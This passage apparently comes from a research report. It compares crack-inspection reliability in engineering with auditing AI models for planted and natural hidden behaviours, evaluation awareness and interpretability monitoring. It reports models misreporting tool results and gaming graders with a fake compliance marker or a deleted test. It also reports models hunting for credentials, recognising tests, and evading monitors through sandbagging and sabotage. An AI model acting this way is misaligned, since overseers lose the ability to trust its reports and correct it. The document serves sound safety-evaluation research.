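The way contractors made the cracks affected how visible they were. Bending a panel tended to leave its cracks open, while pulling it lengthwise could leave them tightly closed, and some panels went through both. The contractors then etched the surface with chemicals, removing between about 0.02 and 0.05 mm of metal. Inspectors do this before a penetrant test, in which a fluorescent liquid seeps into cracks. Eddy-current and X-ray inspections don't require etching, but it made cracks easier to find with those methods too. After the deeper etching, many cracks were visible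 to the eye on close inspection.

The trial also had too few cracks of the sizes that inspectors sometimes find and sometimes miss, so Bishop had to extrapolate some of the results. To get enough cracks for a 90/95 claim, he grouped cracks of very different sizes and took the smallest in the group as the inspector's limit. The cracks in one eddy-current group ranged from 0.43 to 4.5 mm deep.

Suppose an inspector finds 60% of cracks 1 mm deep and 99.9% of cracks deeper than 3 mm. If a group contains one crack of 1 mm and 28 deeper than 3 mm, he has a 58% chance of finding all 29. Under the method, that result would count as a 90% detection rate at 1 mm, although he misses 40% of cracks that size.

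Bishop related penetrant results to the area of the crack face because he couldn't measure how far the cracks were open. Later engineers wrongly took this to mean that any two cracks of equal area are equally detectable. Parker and colleagues found no trial that supports this.

The resulting flaw sizes were too small compared with a modern analysis, so many inspectors could miss cracks larger than the table suggests. The panels also included no unflawed specimens, so the inspectors' false-call rate is unknown. NASA has used the sizes successfully in many programmes, but this is only mildly reassuring about the sizes themselves, because assuming that the flaw is in the worst place adds a safety margin that may have compensated for the error.

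### The cracks missed at North Anna

In early 2012, ultrasonic inspectors at the North Anna nuclear power station in Virginia examined a weld where hot water enters a steam generator and missed five stress corrosion cracks. Workers machining the outside of the weld to prepare it for a reinforcing layer of metal then saw water leaking from it. Two of the cracks went all the way through the wall.

The outer surface of this weld slopes by about 11 degrees. The industry's blind qualification tests included no weld with such a slope, so the plant's owner had bought its own mock-ups. Anderson, Diaz and Doctor (2012) assessed the inspection for the NRC in *Evaluation of Manual Ultrasonic Examinations Applied to Detect Flaws*. They found that the mock-ups reproduced the slope, but said it was unclear whether the metal inside matched that of the real weld. Grain structure can bend and scatter sound,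 so a mock-up with the same shape as the weld may still produce different echoes.

The mock-ups contained eight cracks, fewer than the ten that ASME's rules required. Only three ran in the same direction as the cracks the inspectors later missed, and two of these were outside the industry's specification. Echoes from unintended flaws, or from the implanting process, appeared close to the three cracks and made them hard to pick out. The three cracks' signals were at best about twice as strong as the noise. The demonstration was also open, so the examiners knew where to look. Anderson and colleagues expected that few examiners would have passed a blind test with the same equipment.

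Their computer model of the probe suggested a more basic problem. Even in an ideal material without grains, the beam had only about a quarter of its maximum strength at the inner surface, where the cracks began. They had not yet checked this by experiment. If it is right, the only benefit of a more realistic mock-up would have been that the procedure failed its test.

Accounts of what caused the misses differ. According to Lochbaum's summary in *Nuclear Inspections* (2014), an NRC presentation attributed them to differences between the mock-up and the steam generator. Anderson and colleagues could not identify an exact cause. The inspectors had not recorded their scans, and later machining had changed the shape of the weld and perhaps the cracks. Cumblidge (2014), in *NRC Interest in Human Factors in Nondestructive Examinations*, added that human factors may have contributed. *Final Assessment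 of Manual Ultrasonic Examinations Applied to Detect Flaws* (2014), from the same laboratory, Pacific Northwest, lists several possible causes.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which runs the industry's qualification programme, described the inspection as an examination under ASME's qualification code, but Anderson and colleagues concluded that the plant's approach met neither the intent nor the stated requirements of that code. The NRC's *Notable Failures in Nondestructive Testing* draws the general lesson that reliability "declines sharply" when inspectors depart from qualified procedures. A detection rate measured on one kind of weld is poor evidence about another, even if the only differences are a slope and a different probe.

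### How planting changes an audit

Sheshadri and colleagues varied how they made the model organisms in AuditBench because they expected the method to matter. Averaged over all the tools, the auditing agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned their behaviour from documents and learned by imitation not to confess. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that learned their behaviour from demonstrations and were then trained with KTO not to confess.

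Those two groups differ in two ways, so the gap overstates the effect of documents alone. The source of the behaviour made a modest difference to an agent that could only chat, but a very large one to text completion with a helper model. That tool has the model continue plain text, the same format as the training documents. A model that picked up a behaviour from badly chosen rewards would not have learned it from such documents, so this tool might lose much of its lead on natural defects.

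The way a defect is planted can also make it easier for white-box tools to find. Minder and colleagues (2025), cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that narrow fine-tuning, or further training on a single subject, changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. An agent that compared activations before and after such training inferred the subject much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. This is probably because, when every training example concerns cake, the model can improve by shifting its activations towards cake in all contexts. A behaviour that arises during ordinary training develops alongside thousands of other changes, so its traces may be much harder to isolate.

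It would be easy to conclude that model organisms are always too easy to audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that careless planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. They argue that researchers should check three things: whether the model shows the behaviour, whether it has kept its general abilities, and whether its reasoning and activations still resemble those of the original model. Of the eleven earlier works they review, all measured the behaviour, but none fully measured whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation. (AuditBench's current version does include checks for a loss of instruction-following.)

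One set of organisms they re-examined, Pando, consists of small models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Its makers trained the models to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and one gave no reasons when an auditor asked it to explain its decision. Questioning such a model fails because this training damaged it, even if it would otherwise have revealed the rule. A comparison on these models would therefore be unfair to black-box methods.

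Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the Pando models on the same rules with a gentler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which restored much of the lost ability. DPO uses pairs of better and worse answers instead of examples to imitate. The logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered most. In a second set of 19 organisms, the lens also did better on models with more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and better conversation (0.61). Two of them showed their planted behaviour equally often, 71% of the time, but one repeated itself when asked ordinary questions, and fewer of the relevant words appeared in its logit lens readings. All of these models were small, with one or two billion weights, and the 19 organisms shared just three behaviours, so the correlations are only suggestive.

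The same study complicates an earlier remedy. Minder and colleagues recommended mixing ordinary conversations into the training data to make the traces of planting less obvious. Wang and colleagues found that in some organisms this went together with worse conversation and less natural reasoning, and they advise against adding such data arbitrarily. They prefer to average the organism's weights with those of the original model:

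W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_organism

where q is between 0 and 1. Lower values of q preserve more of the original model but weaken the planted behaviour. They tried this on a new set of organisms with medical biases, one of which was a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis because the patient was a woman. Averaging preserved more of the original model's abilities, and an auditing agent's success again varied with the condition of the organism.

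When a defect is planted can also matter. The introspection adapter of Shenoy and colleagues described two AuditBench behaviours in only 8% and 10% of responses when the behaviours had been in the model throughout the adapter's training, less than half the rate for newly planted ones. Without the adapter, the models never described them. The lower figures are probably the better guide to a production model, whose unintended behaviours would usually be present before anyone trained an adapter for it. But researchers had also planted the older behaviours, by the same kind of narrow training, so the experiment compared early planting with late planting and did not include a natural defect.

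The closest example of a natural defect in this work is one of the 16 biases that the adapter brought out in the copy of the reward-exploiting model. The model acquired this bias by generalising from its training, without being trained directly to show it. One example cannot establish a detection rate, but researchers could produce more by withholding some behaviours from training and seeing which ones appear.

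### A POD curve for an audit

To plot a probability-of-detection (POD) curve for audits, a researcher would need a numerical measure of hidden behaviours equivalent to crack size. Annis and Gandossi describe size as the most influential single factor in whether an inspector finds a crack, other things being equal. Crack size also appears in the formula for stress intensity, so an engineer can use one measurement to estimate both how likely inspectors are to find a crack and how close it is to breaking the part.

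The most obvious candidate for a model is the frequency of the behaviour. Suppose that an auditor reads 200 independent conversations and recognises the behaviour whenever it appears. If it appears in a fraction f of conversations, her chance of finding it is

POD(f) = 1 − (1 − f)²⁰⁰

The probability of detection is 18% for a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 conversations and 87% for one that appears once in 100. It reaches 90% at a frequency of about 1.15%, which would be the audit's a90.

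The formula is sound, but f, the frequency of a behaviour, depends on who is talking to the model, whereas a crack's length doesn't depend on who inspects it. For the AuditBench models that praise only Anthropic researchers, f would be near zero in a random sample of conversations and high inside Anthropic. Frequency is also a poor measure of danger, and it may not predict whether a white-box tool will succeed, since the tool might detect the mechanism of a behaviour that never appears in the sample.

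Sheshadri and colleagues measured the strength of each planted behaviour by writing 50 scenarios designed to bring it out and counting how often it appeared. A researcher could plot detection against that number. But an auditor could not get the number for an ordinary model, because writing the scenarios requires already knowing the behaviour.

Another candidate for the axis is the q in Wang and colleagues' formula. A researcher could make versions of one organism with q at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and find the weakest version that an auditor can detect. This resembles growing a crack in one specimen and inspecting it at intervals. It could be a good way to compare two tools, but a naturally occurring behaviour has no q, so a developer would not know where to place it on the curve. The developer would most like the axis to show harm, but there is no reason to expect more harmful behaviours to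 be easier for auditors to find, so the curve might be flat or even slope downwards.

The number of defects is a separate problem. AuditBench has 14 behaviours, 56 models and, for each set of tools, 896 runs. Suppose that an agent with some tool succeeded in every run. The detection rate that a researcher could claim with 95% confidence depends on what she counts as an independent defect:

| What counts as one defect | Number of successes | Detection rate shown with 95% confidence |
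|---|---|---|
| A run | 896 | 99.7% |
| A model | 56 | 95% |
| A behaviour | 14 | 81% |

Only the last row comes close to showing how often the agent would find a new behaviour. Sixteen runs on one model, like sixteen inspections of one crack, show how consistently the agent finds that behaviour, but not how often it would find others. Four models with the same behaviour are somewhat more informative because their training differed, but they still share whatever makes the behaviour easy or hard to notice.

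Runs on the same behaviour tend to have similar results. With chat alone, the agent found one behaviour in 60 of its 64 runs and another in only 17. The overall success rate of 35.5% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points if all 896 runs are independent, and nearly 13 points if only the 14 behaviours are independent and all the runs on a behaviour have the same result. The true standard error is somewhere in between. Comparisons between two tools are more precise because both are tested on the same behaviours, but a researcher who wants to know which tool would do better on new behaviours still has only 14 cases.

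Even the 81% figure assumes a random sample of all the hidden behaviours a model might have. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the behaviours, and there is no list to sample from. The statistics can't correct for this. Flaws in steel test pieces aren't a random sample either, but engineers know which types of crack occur in a given weld and can use wave physics to argue that the test flaws are at least as hard to find as natural ones. European nuclear plants rely heavily on such arguments. Annis and Gandossi explain that inspectors there write a technical justification, which combines physical reasoning with trials on test pieces, partly because they have too few realistic cracks for a POD curve. To write a similar justification for a model, a developer would need a theory of how hidden behaviours arise.

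Fitting a detection curve would require still more data. Annis and Gandossi warn that with fewer than 60 flaws in a hit/miss trial, the calculation may not converge, or may produce a curve that shows larger flaws as harder to find. For audits, researchers would need at least 60 distinct behaviours, graded on a scale that auditors could also apply to an unfamiliar model.

### Why researchers still plant defects

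An inspector cannot count the natural flaws she misses. In the NRC's comparison of radiography and ultrasound, radiography found 58 unintended flaws and ultrasound found 52, with 20 found by both. If the two methods had missed flaws independently, the overlap would imply about 150 flaws in all (58 × 52 / 20). But the methods tend to detect different types of flaw, which reduces the overlap and makes this estimate too high. The researchers could calculate a reliable miss rate only for the flaws they had ordered from the manufacturer.

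AuditBench also gives no credit for finding natural faults. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the faults that the original Llama model already had, but the grader checks an agent's guesses only against the planted behaviour.

Planted defects also let researchers correct their mistakes. Bishop's specimens were cut up after the inspections to measure every crack, and his report recorded each inspector's hits and misses, so NASA could reanalyse the results with better statistics almost fifty years later. An AI developer can keep even better records, since the organisms, prompts and answers are files, and another team can rerun the tests. AuditBench's models are public, and Wang and colleagues could retrain the Pando organisms because the original makers had released them.

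Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on model organisms made in several ways, because nobody knows which way best represents future models. This at least reveals when a tool works with only one method of planting. NASA's stricter rule, that artificial flaws should be at least as hard to find as natural ones, is difficult to apply to models. Wang and colleagues' checks can show that an organism still resembles the model it came from, but not that its planted behaviour resembles a natural one.

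To judge whether planted defects resemble natural ones, researchers need natural examples. When the NRC sponsored a round robin on steam-generator tubes, experts from industry, the regulator and Argonne National Laboratory reviewed the signals from the laboratory-grown cracks in the mock-up. Specialists can judge whether such signals look natural because they have seen signals from cracked tubes in service. Auditors of neural networks would need a collection of unintended behaviours from real models, with a record of what each tool showed before anyone had identified the behaviour.

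## What reading internals has found in production models

Researchers have begun to collect a small number of unintended behaviours from real models. In 2026 Anthropic applied its interpretability tools to models it was preparing to deploy and described some of the results in system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and tests. Nobody had planted these behaviours, so the researchers had no known answers to compare with and had to confirm each reading another way.

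### Answers in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, for unknown reasons. Anthropic describes one case in which a distressed user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room. The researchers used an early natural language autoencoder to describe the model's activations in words. Its descriptions mentioned Russian at the word "next", before the user had mentioned vodka.

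A sparse autoencoder's feature for Russia became active at the same word. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They also examined five conversations in which the model had switched to five different languages. In each one, the descriptions repeatedly named the language the model later used and hardly ever named another foreign language, whereas a tool inventing languages at random would have named others too.

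These readings led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to the half-translated training data described earlier. That discovery is the best check because it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of an activation. The two autoencoders read the same model's activations, so their agreement mainly rules out errors peculiar to one tool. To learn how much of the fault the bad examples caused, a developer would have to retrain the model without them.

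The readings were useful because they gave programmers something specific to search for in a training set too large for anyone to read in full, such as English prompts with answers in another language.

### A false report of a correct answer

Anthropic found another fault in Opus 4.6 by testing its behaviour. The model sometimes misrepresented what a software tool had returned. In one test, a user asked it to run a calculation with a tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer.

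Anthropic's researchers first noticed active features related to bugs and deception, so they asked whether the model had meant to deceive the user. They computed an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how strongly features influenced an output. The graph showed that the model had already calculated the answer while processing the question, before it called the tool. A feature for numbers ending in 91, from this early calculation, outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92, from the tool's result.

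The timing of the other readings fits this explanation. Descriptions of the activations mentioned deception when the model gave the false report, but not in the tokens before it. The researchers also had the model write the user's next message, and it wrote questions such as "are you sure the output is 491?" They concluded that the model had copied its own earlier answer and only then represented its report as misleading.

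An investigator who looked only at the deception features would have reported that the model planned to lie. The features were active, but he would have misjudged what they meant, much as the NRC's analysts detected a flaw in a weld but disagreed about its type. The model's behaviour was a fault either way, since the user received a false report of the tool's result. But a developer might use quite different methods to correct a habit of ignoring tools and an intention to deceive.

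The attribution graph is a separate method from the autoencoder, but it also depends on learned features and approximate gradients. The simulated user messages depend on neither, but they show only that the model could recognise the mismatch afterwards. Of this evidence, only the graph relates directly to why the model wrote 491.

### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two training episodes in which the model seemed to be reasoning about how a grader would judge its work, although nothing it wrote mentioned grading.

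In one episode, the model had to complete a task without macros, which are small programs that automate steps in an application. It used them anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script, though the line had no function. Descriptions of the model's activations at that point called the line a compliance marker and a trick to mislead automated checks.

In the other episode, the model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test. The model deleted that test's file, arguing that removing a file is different from modifying it, and then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Descriptions of about 10% of the tokens referred to a grader, and some mentioned worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

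Anyone who read the script or the list of deleted files could have found the misconduct. The descriptions of the model's internals added a likely motive, but the independent evidence for it is weak. When the model deleted the file, a sparse autoencoder showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspects the autoencoder was too small to have learned one, and trusts the descriptions because they mentioned grading so often.

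Repetition is less convincing here than when a tool describes the input text. The instructions for the second task said that most of the reward would come from making the tests pass, so a description-writing model might infer from this context that the model it was describing was thinking about a grader, and repeat that inference at many tokens. Anthropic also didn't test whether the apparent reasoning about a grader affected what the model did.

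Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run such a test on Opus 4.6, in a much simpler setting. They asked the model for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the descriptions of its activations so that "reward" became "penalty", and used the difference as a steering vector. This vector made the model give odd numbers more often than a random vector did. The model's representation of the reward therefore influenced its choice, at least in this setting. But the effect was fragile and apparently did not occur on the public version of the model.

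Anthropic has also treated the absence of a reading as evidence. Opus 4.6 refused to help a researcher make safety tests harder to recognise, claiming that this would undermine the tests. This made so little sense that the researchers wondered whether it was a cover story. They found that features for harmful requests were active on the user's message before the model began to answer, but saw no new signs of concealment when it gave its reasons. This suggests that the model had mistaken the request for a harmful one. Such evidence needs care because the dictionary may lack the relevant feature, as it did with the grader feature in Mythos Preview. Here, however, the dictionary contained features for deception, and some were active elsewhere in the same conversation.

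### Monitoring a model during training

Anthropic also used sparse autoencoder features to screen Mythos Preview's training transcripts on a large scale. The researchers found features for a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of tests. They then sampled transcripts and flagged any in which one of these features reached the top 1% of values in a comparison set. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts. The researchers discarded groups in which Mythos Preview was only reading about a concept or writing fiction, and read the most worrying of the rest.

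The 1% threshold controls how many transcripts people have to consider, and it has no known relation to danger. If there were, for example, 50 features that varied independently, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed the threshold for at least one. The later filtering therefore matters as much as the features.

One flagged transcript revealed a bug in the training task. The model had to delete some files but had no deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. As it considered doing this, a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active. The solution was valid, so a grader who looked only at the result would have had no reason to object. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong could teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

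Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that this monitoring revealed, but never rewarded or penalised the model for its feature values. That was probably wise, since a model penalised for activating the deception feature might learn to deceive without activating it.

In another case, the readings helped show when the misconduct began. Researchers had told an early version of the model not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating became active after it saw the answer, and it submitted that answer with a deliberately widened margin of error. The model wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look plausible, so an investigator could have found the cover-up without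 reading activations.

Unlike a deeper crack, a stronger reading on such features doesn't always indicate a worse problem, as an experiment on another early version showed. The model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it didn't have, and a feature for unsafe code was active during the search. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model searched less and tried to complete the task by ordinary means. When they amplified it, the model also searched less, because it more often stopped and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification reduced it.

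Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the forbidden action and its wrongness. All else being equal, a deeper crack raises the stress intensity, so an engineer can set a maximum depth. A developer can't set a maximum for this feature in the same way, because a higher value may make the model more likely to refuse.

### An object that can recognise the inspection

Inspecting a crack does not change it. Its echo may be weaker when a plant is shut down, if the change in load lets its faces close, but that depends on the stress in the metal, not on the inspection. A language model, however, receives a behavioural test as part of its input. If it recognises the test and behaves better because of it, the result will not apply to ordinary use.

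Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Then

rate in tests = (1 − r) × rate when it sees no test

where r is the fraction of tests it recognises. A tester who observes misbehaviour in 1% of tests can draw very different conclusions depending on r:

| Fraction of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour when it sees no test |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |

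The model's remarks give only a rough estimate of r, because the model may recognise a test without saying so. Investigators therefore look for evaluation awareness in the activations.

Testers' mistakes can reveal to a model that it is being tested. During Opus 4.6's training, one class of features for recognising tests was active for a genuine reason in about one transcript in 1,000, usually when the model also said it suspected a test. In some of these cases, its instructions concerned an empty database or asked it to prove a false theorem.

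A model may also recognise a test because researchers have published it. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a prompt in the format of a well-known December 2024 experiment featuring a fictional company called Jones Foods. The model's answer did not refer to the experiment, but descriptions of its activations mentioned both the company and the date.

### Measuring awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured Opus 4.6's awareness with the 50-token samples described earlier. A language model judged whether each description referred to an evaluation, not counting remarks that a question looked like an exam. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their grades matched the model's on 97%.

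They flagged 4% of ordinary coding conversations and less than 1% of conversations that claude.ai users had agreed to share for training. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of conversations, and in seven of those ten, the model never said that it might be in a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. Some descriptions mentioned SWE-bench by name.

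The 4% comes from only 50 conversations, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate in coding use runs from about 0.5% to 14%. A rate of 26% is clearly above that range, but a rate just over 5% may be no different from the rate in ordinary use.

Nobody can check these readings against what the model believed, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect awareness and saw whether the readings changed as expected. They steered the model towards and away from awareness, and they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more natural. A multiple-choice chemistry problem, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

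On one evaluation, the readings flagged fewer conversations than the model's own words did. This was a blackmail test in which the model learns that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. It was the only evaluation where the model openly mentioned a test in more than 5% of conversations. Sampling few tokens was only part of the problem. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to these remarks didn't mention a test, so reading more tokens would not necessarily have helped.

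### Why the figures are only relative

The share of conversations flagged depends on how many tokens the researchers read. Suppose that a description mentions a test at 0.6% of tokens, independently and at the same rate in every conversation. The chance of flagging a conversation after reading n tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.006)ⁿ

which is 6% for 10 tokens, 26% for 50 and 70% for 200. The model is equally aware in each case. A rate of 26% therefore doesn't mean that the model thought it was in a test 26% of the time, and a tester can't use it as r in the earlier formula. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare evaluations or conditions.

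The unit of counting matters too. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic read the token just before each of the model's turns in its automated behavioural audits, after removing scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation:

| Unit | Share with signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| One turn by the model | 7.6%, with another 9.4% unclear |
| One conversation, as the model saw it | About 29% (unspoken awareness only) |
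| One full investigation, with all its conversations | More than half |

The last figure may be inflated, because some investigations ended with open discussion of testing. In internal coding use, Anthropic found unspoken awareness in only 7 of about 2,700 turns (0.3%). The difference between this rate and 7.6% is good evidence that the readings respond to something in the audits. But part of the difference may come from the audits' subject matter, since real conversations about equally dramatic topics might also produce more false calls.

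Different tools can also give different results. Anthropic built a probe for test awareness by comparing prompts that did and didn't describe the situation as a test. Its scores were noisy and correlated only weakly with judgements based on the written descriptions. The researchers were more confident about conversations that both methods flagged, such as one in which a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium through the model.

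Comparing models from different companies is even harder. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. This figure does not show whether Astra recognises tests more often than Mythos Preview, because the percentages for the two models come from different tests.

### Suppressing the recognition of tests

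A developer with white-box access can try to reduce r instead of estimating it. Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from representations of being tested or monitored, as it had done with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Misbehaviour in the automated audits rose moderately, mostly because the model became more willing to help people with harmful requests. The steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Steering had little effect on deception, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

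A tester could not perform this experiment through the model's inputs and outputs alone. Still, its result only approximates the model's behaviour in real use. The model may have still recognised some tests, in which case the true rate of misbehaviour would be higher. The steering vectors may also have weakened its general caution, which would make the measured rate too high. Anthropic compared the results with those of unrelated vectors, which had smaller effects, but this control can't rule out that the steering vectors weakened the model's caution.

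The cases so far involve models that nobody had trained to defeat an audit. In stress tests, models have misled both white-box and black-box audits.

### What developers decided

Reading models' internals has led Anthropic to change training tasks and look for bad data, but its role in release decisions is less clear. The system card for Opus 4.6 describes interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Anthropic found that some kinds of misbehaviour had increased, such as taking too much initiative when operating a computer, but none reached a level that affected its deployment assessment. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists exploratory interpretability as one of several lines of evidence that a model could not undermine its own alignment assessment.

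Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review for Mythos Preview before staff could use an early version widely. It later decided against general release and gave the model to a small number of partners for cyber defence. Anthropic said it limited the release because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and did not cite the readings about graders or tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 also summarises its evaluation of severe risks in terms of capability, concluding that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model.

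By June 2026, these documents regularly included unfavourable readings. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. The summary lists this among the findings of the alignment assessment, alongside the judgement that the model behaved better than other developers' models.

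OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) bases its case on behavioural evaluations, safeguards and monitoring, including of the reasoning the model writes before it answers. It does not mention activations. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI asked it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI concluded that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond written reasoning.

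OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model reasons about grading or monitoring, but this measure counts only what the model writes. It would have missed the two Mythos Preview episodes, in which the model never mentioned a grader. The card also describes how OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluation after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems during an evaluation. Soon afterwards, OpenAI added monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a run. Models based on Astra must also go through alignment evaluations before wider internal use.

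OpenAI's threshold for cyber risk is based on what a model can do. OpenAI defines a model as "Critical" if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Because Astra reached this level, OpenAI released it with added safeguards.

A weld inspector compares a flaw with a limit in the welding code. The inspector may measure the flaw badly, but everyone can see which limit applies and whether the recorded measurement exceeds it. Anthropic, in its explanation of the Mythos Preview decision, did not specify a level of any internal reading that would have stopped the release, and neither did OpenAI in its overview of Astra. When Anthropic's researchers found signs that Mythos Preview was trying to fool a grader, they had to judge for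 themselves how much weight to give them.
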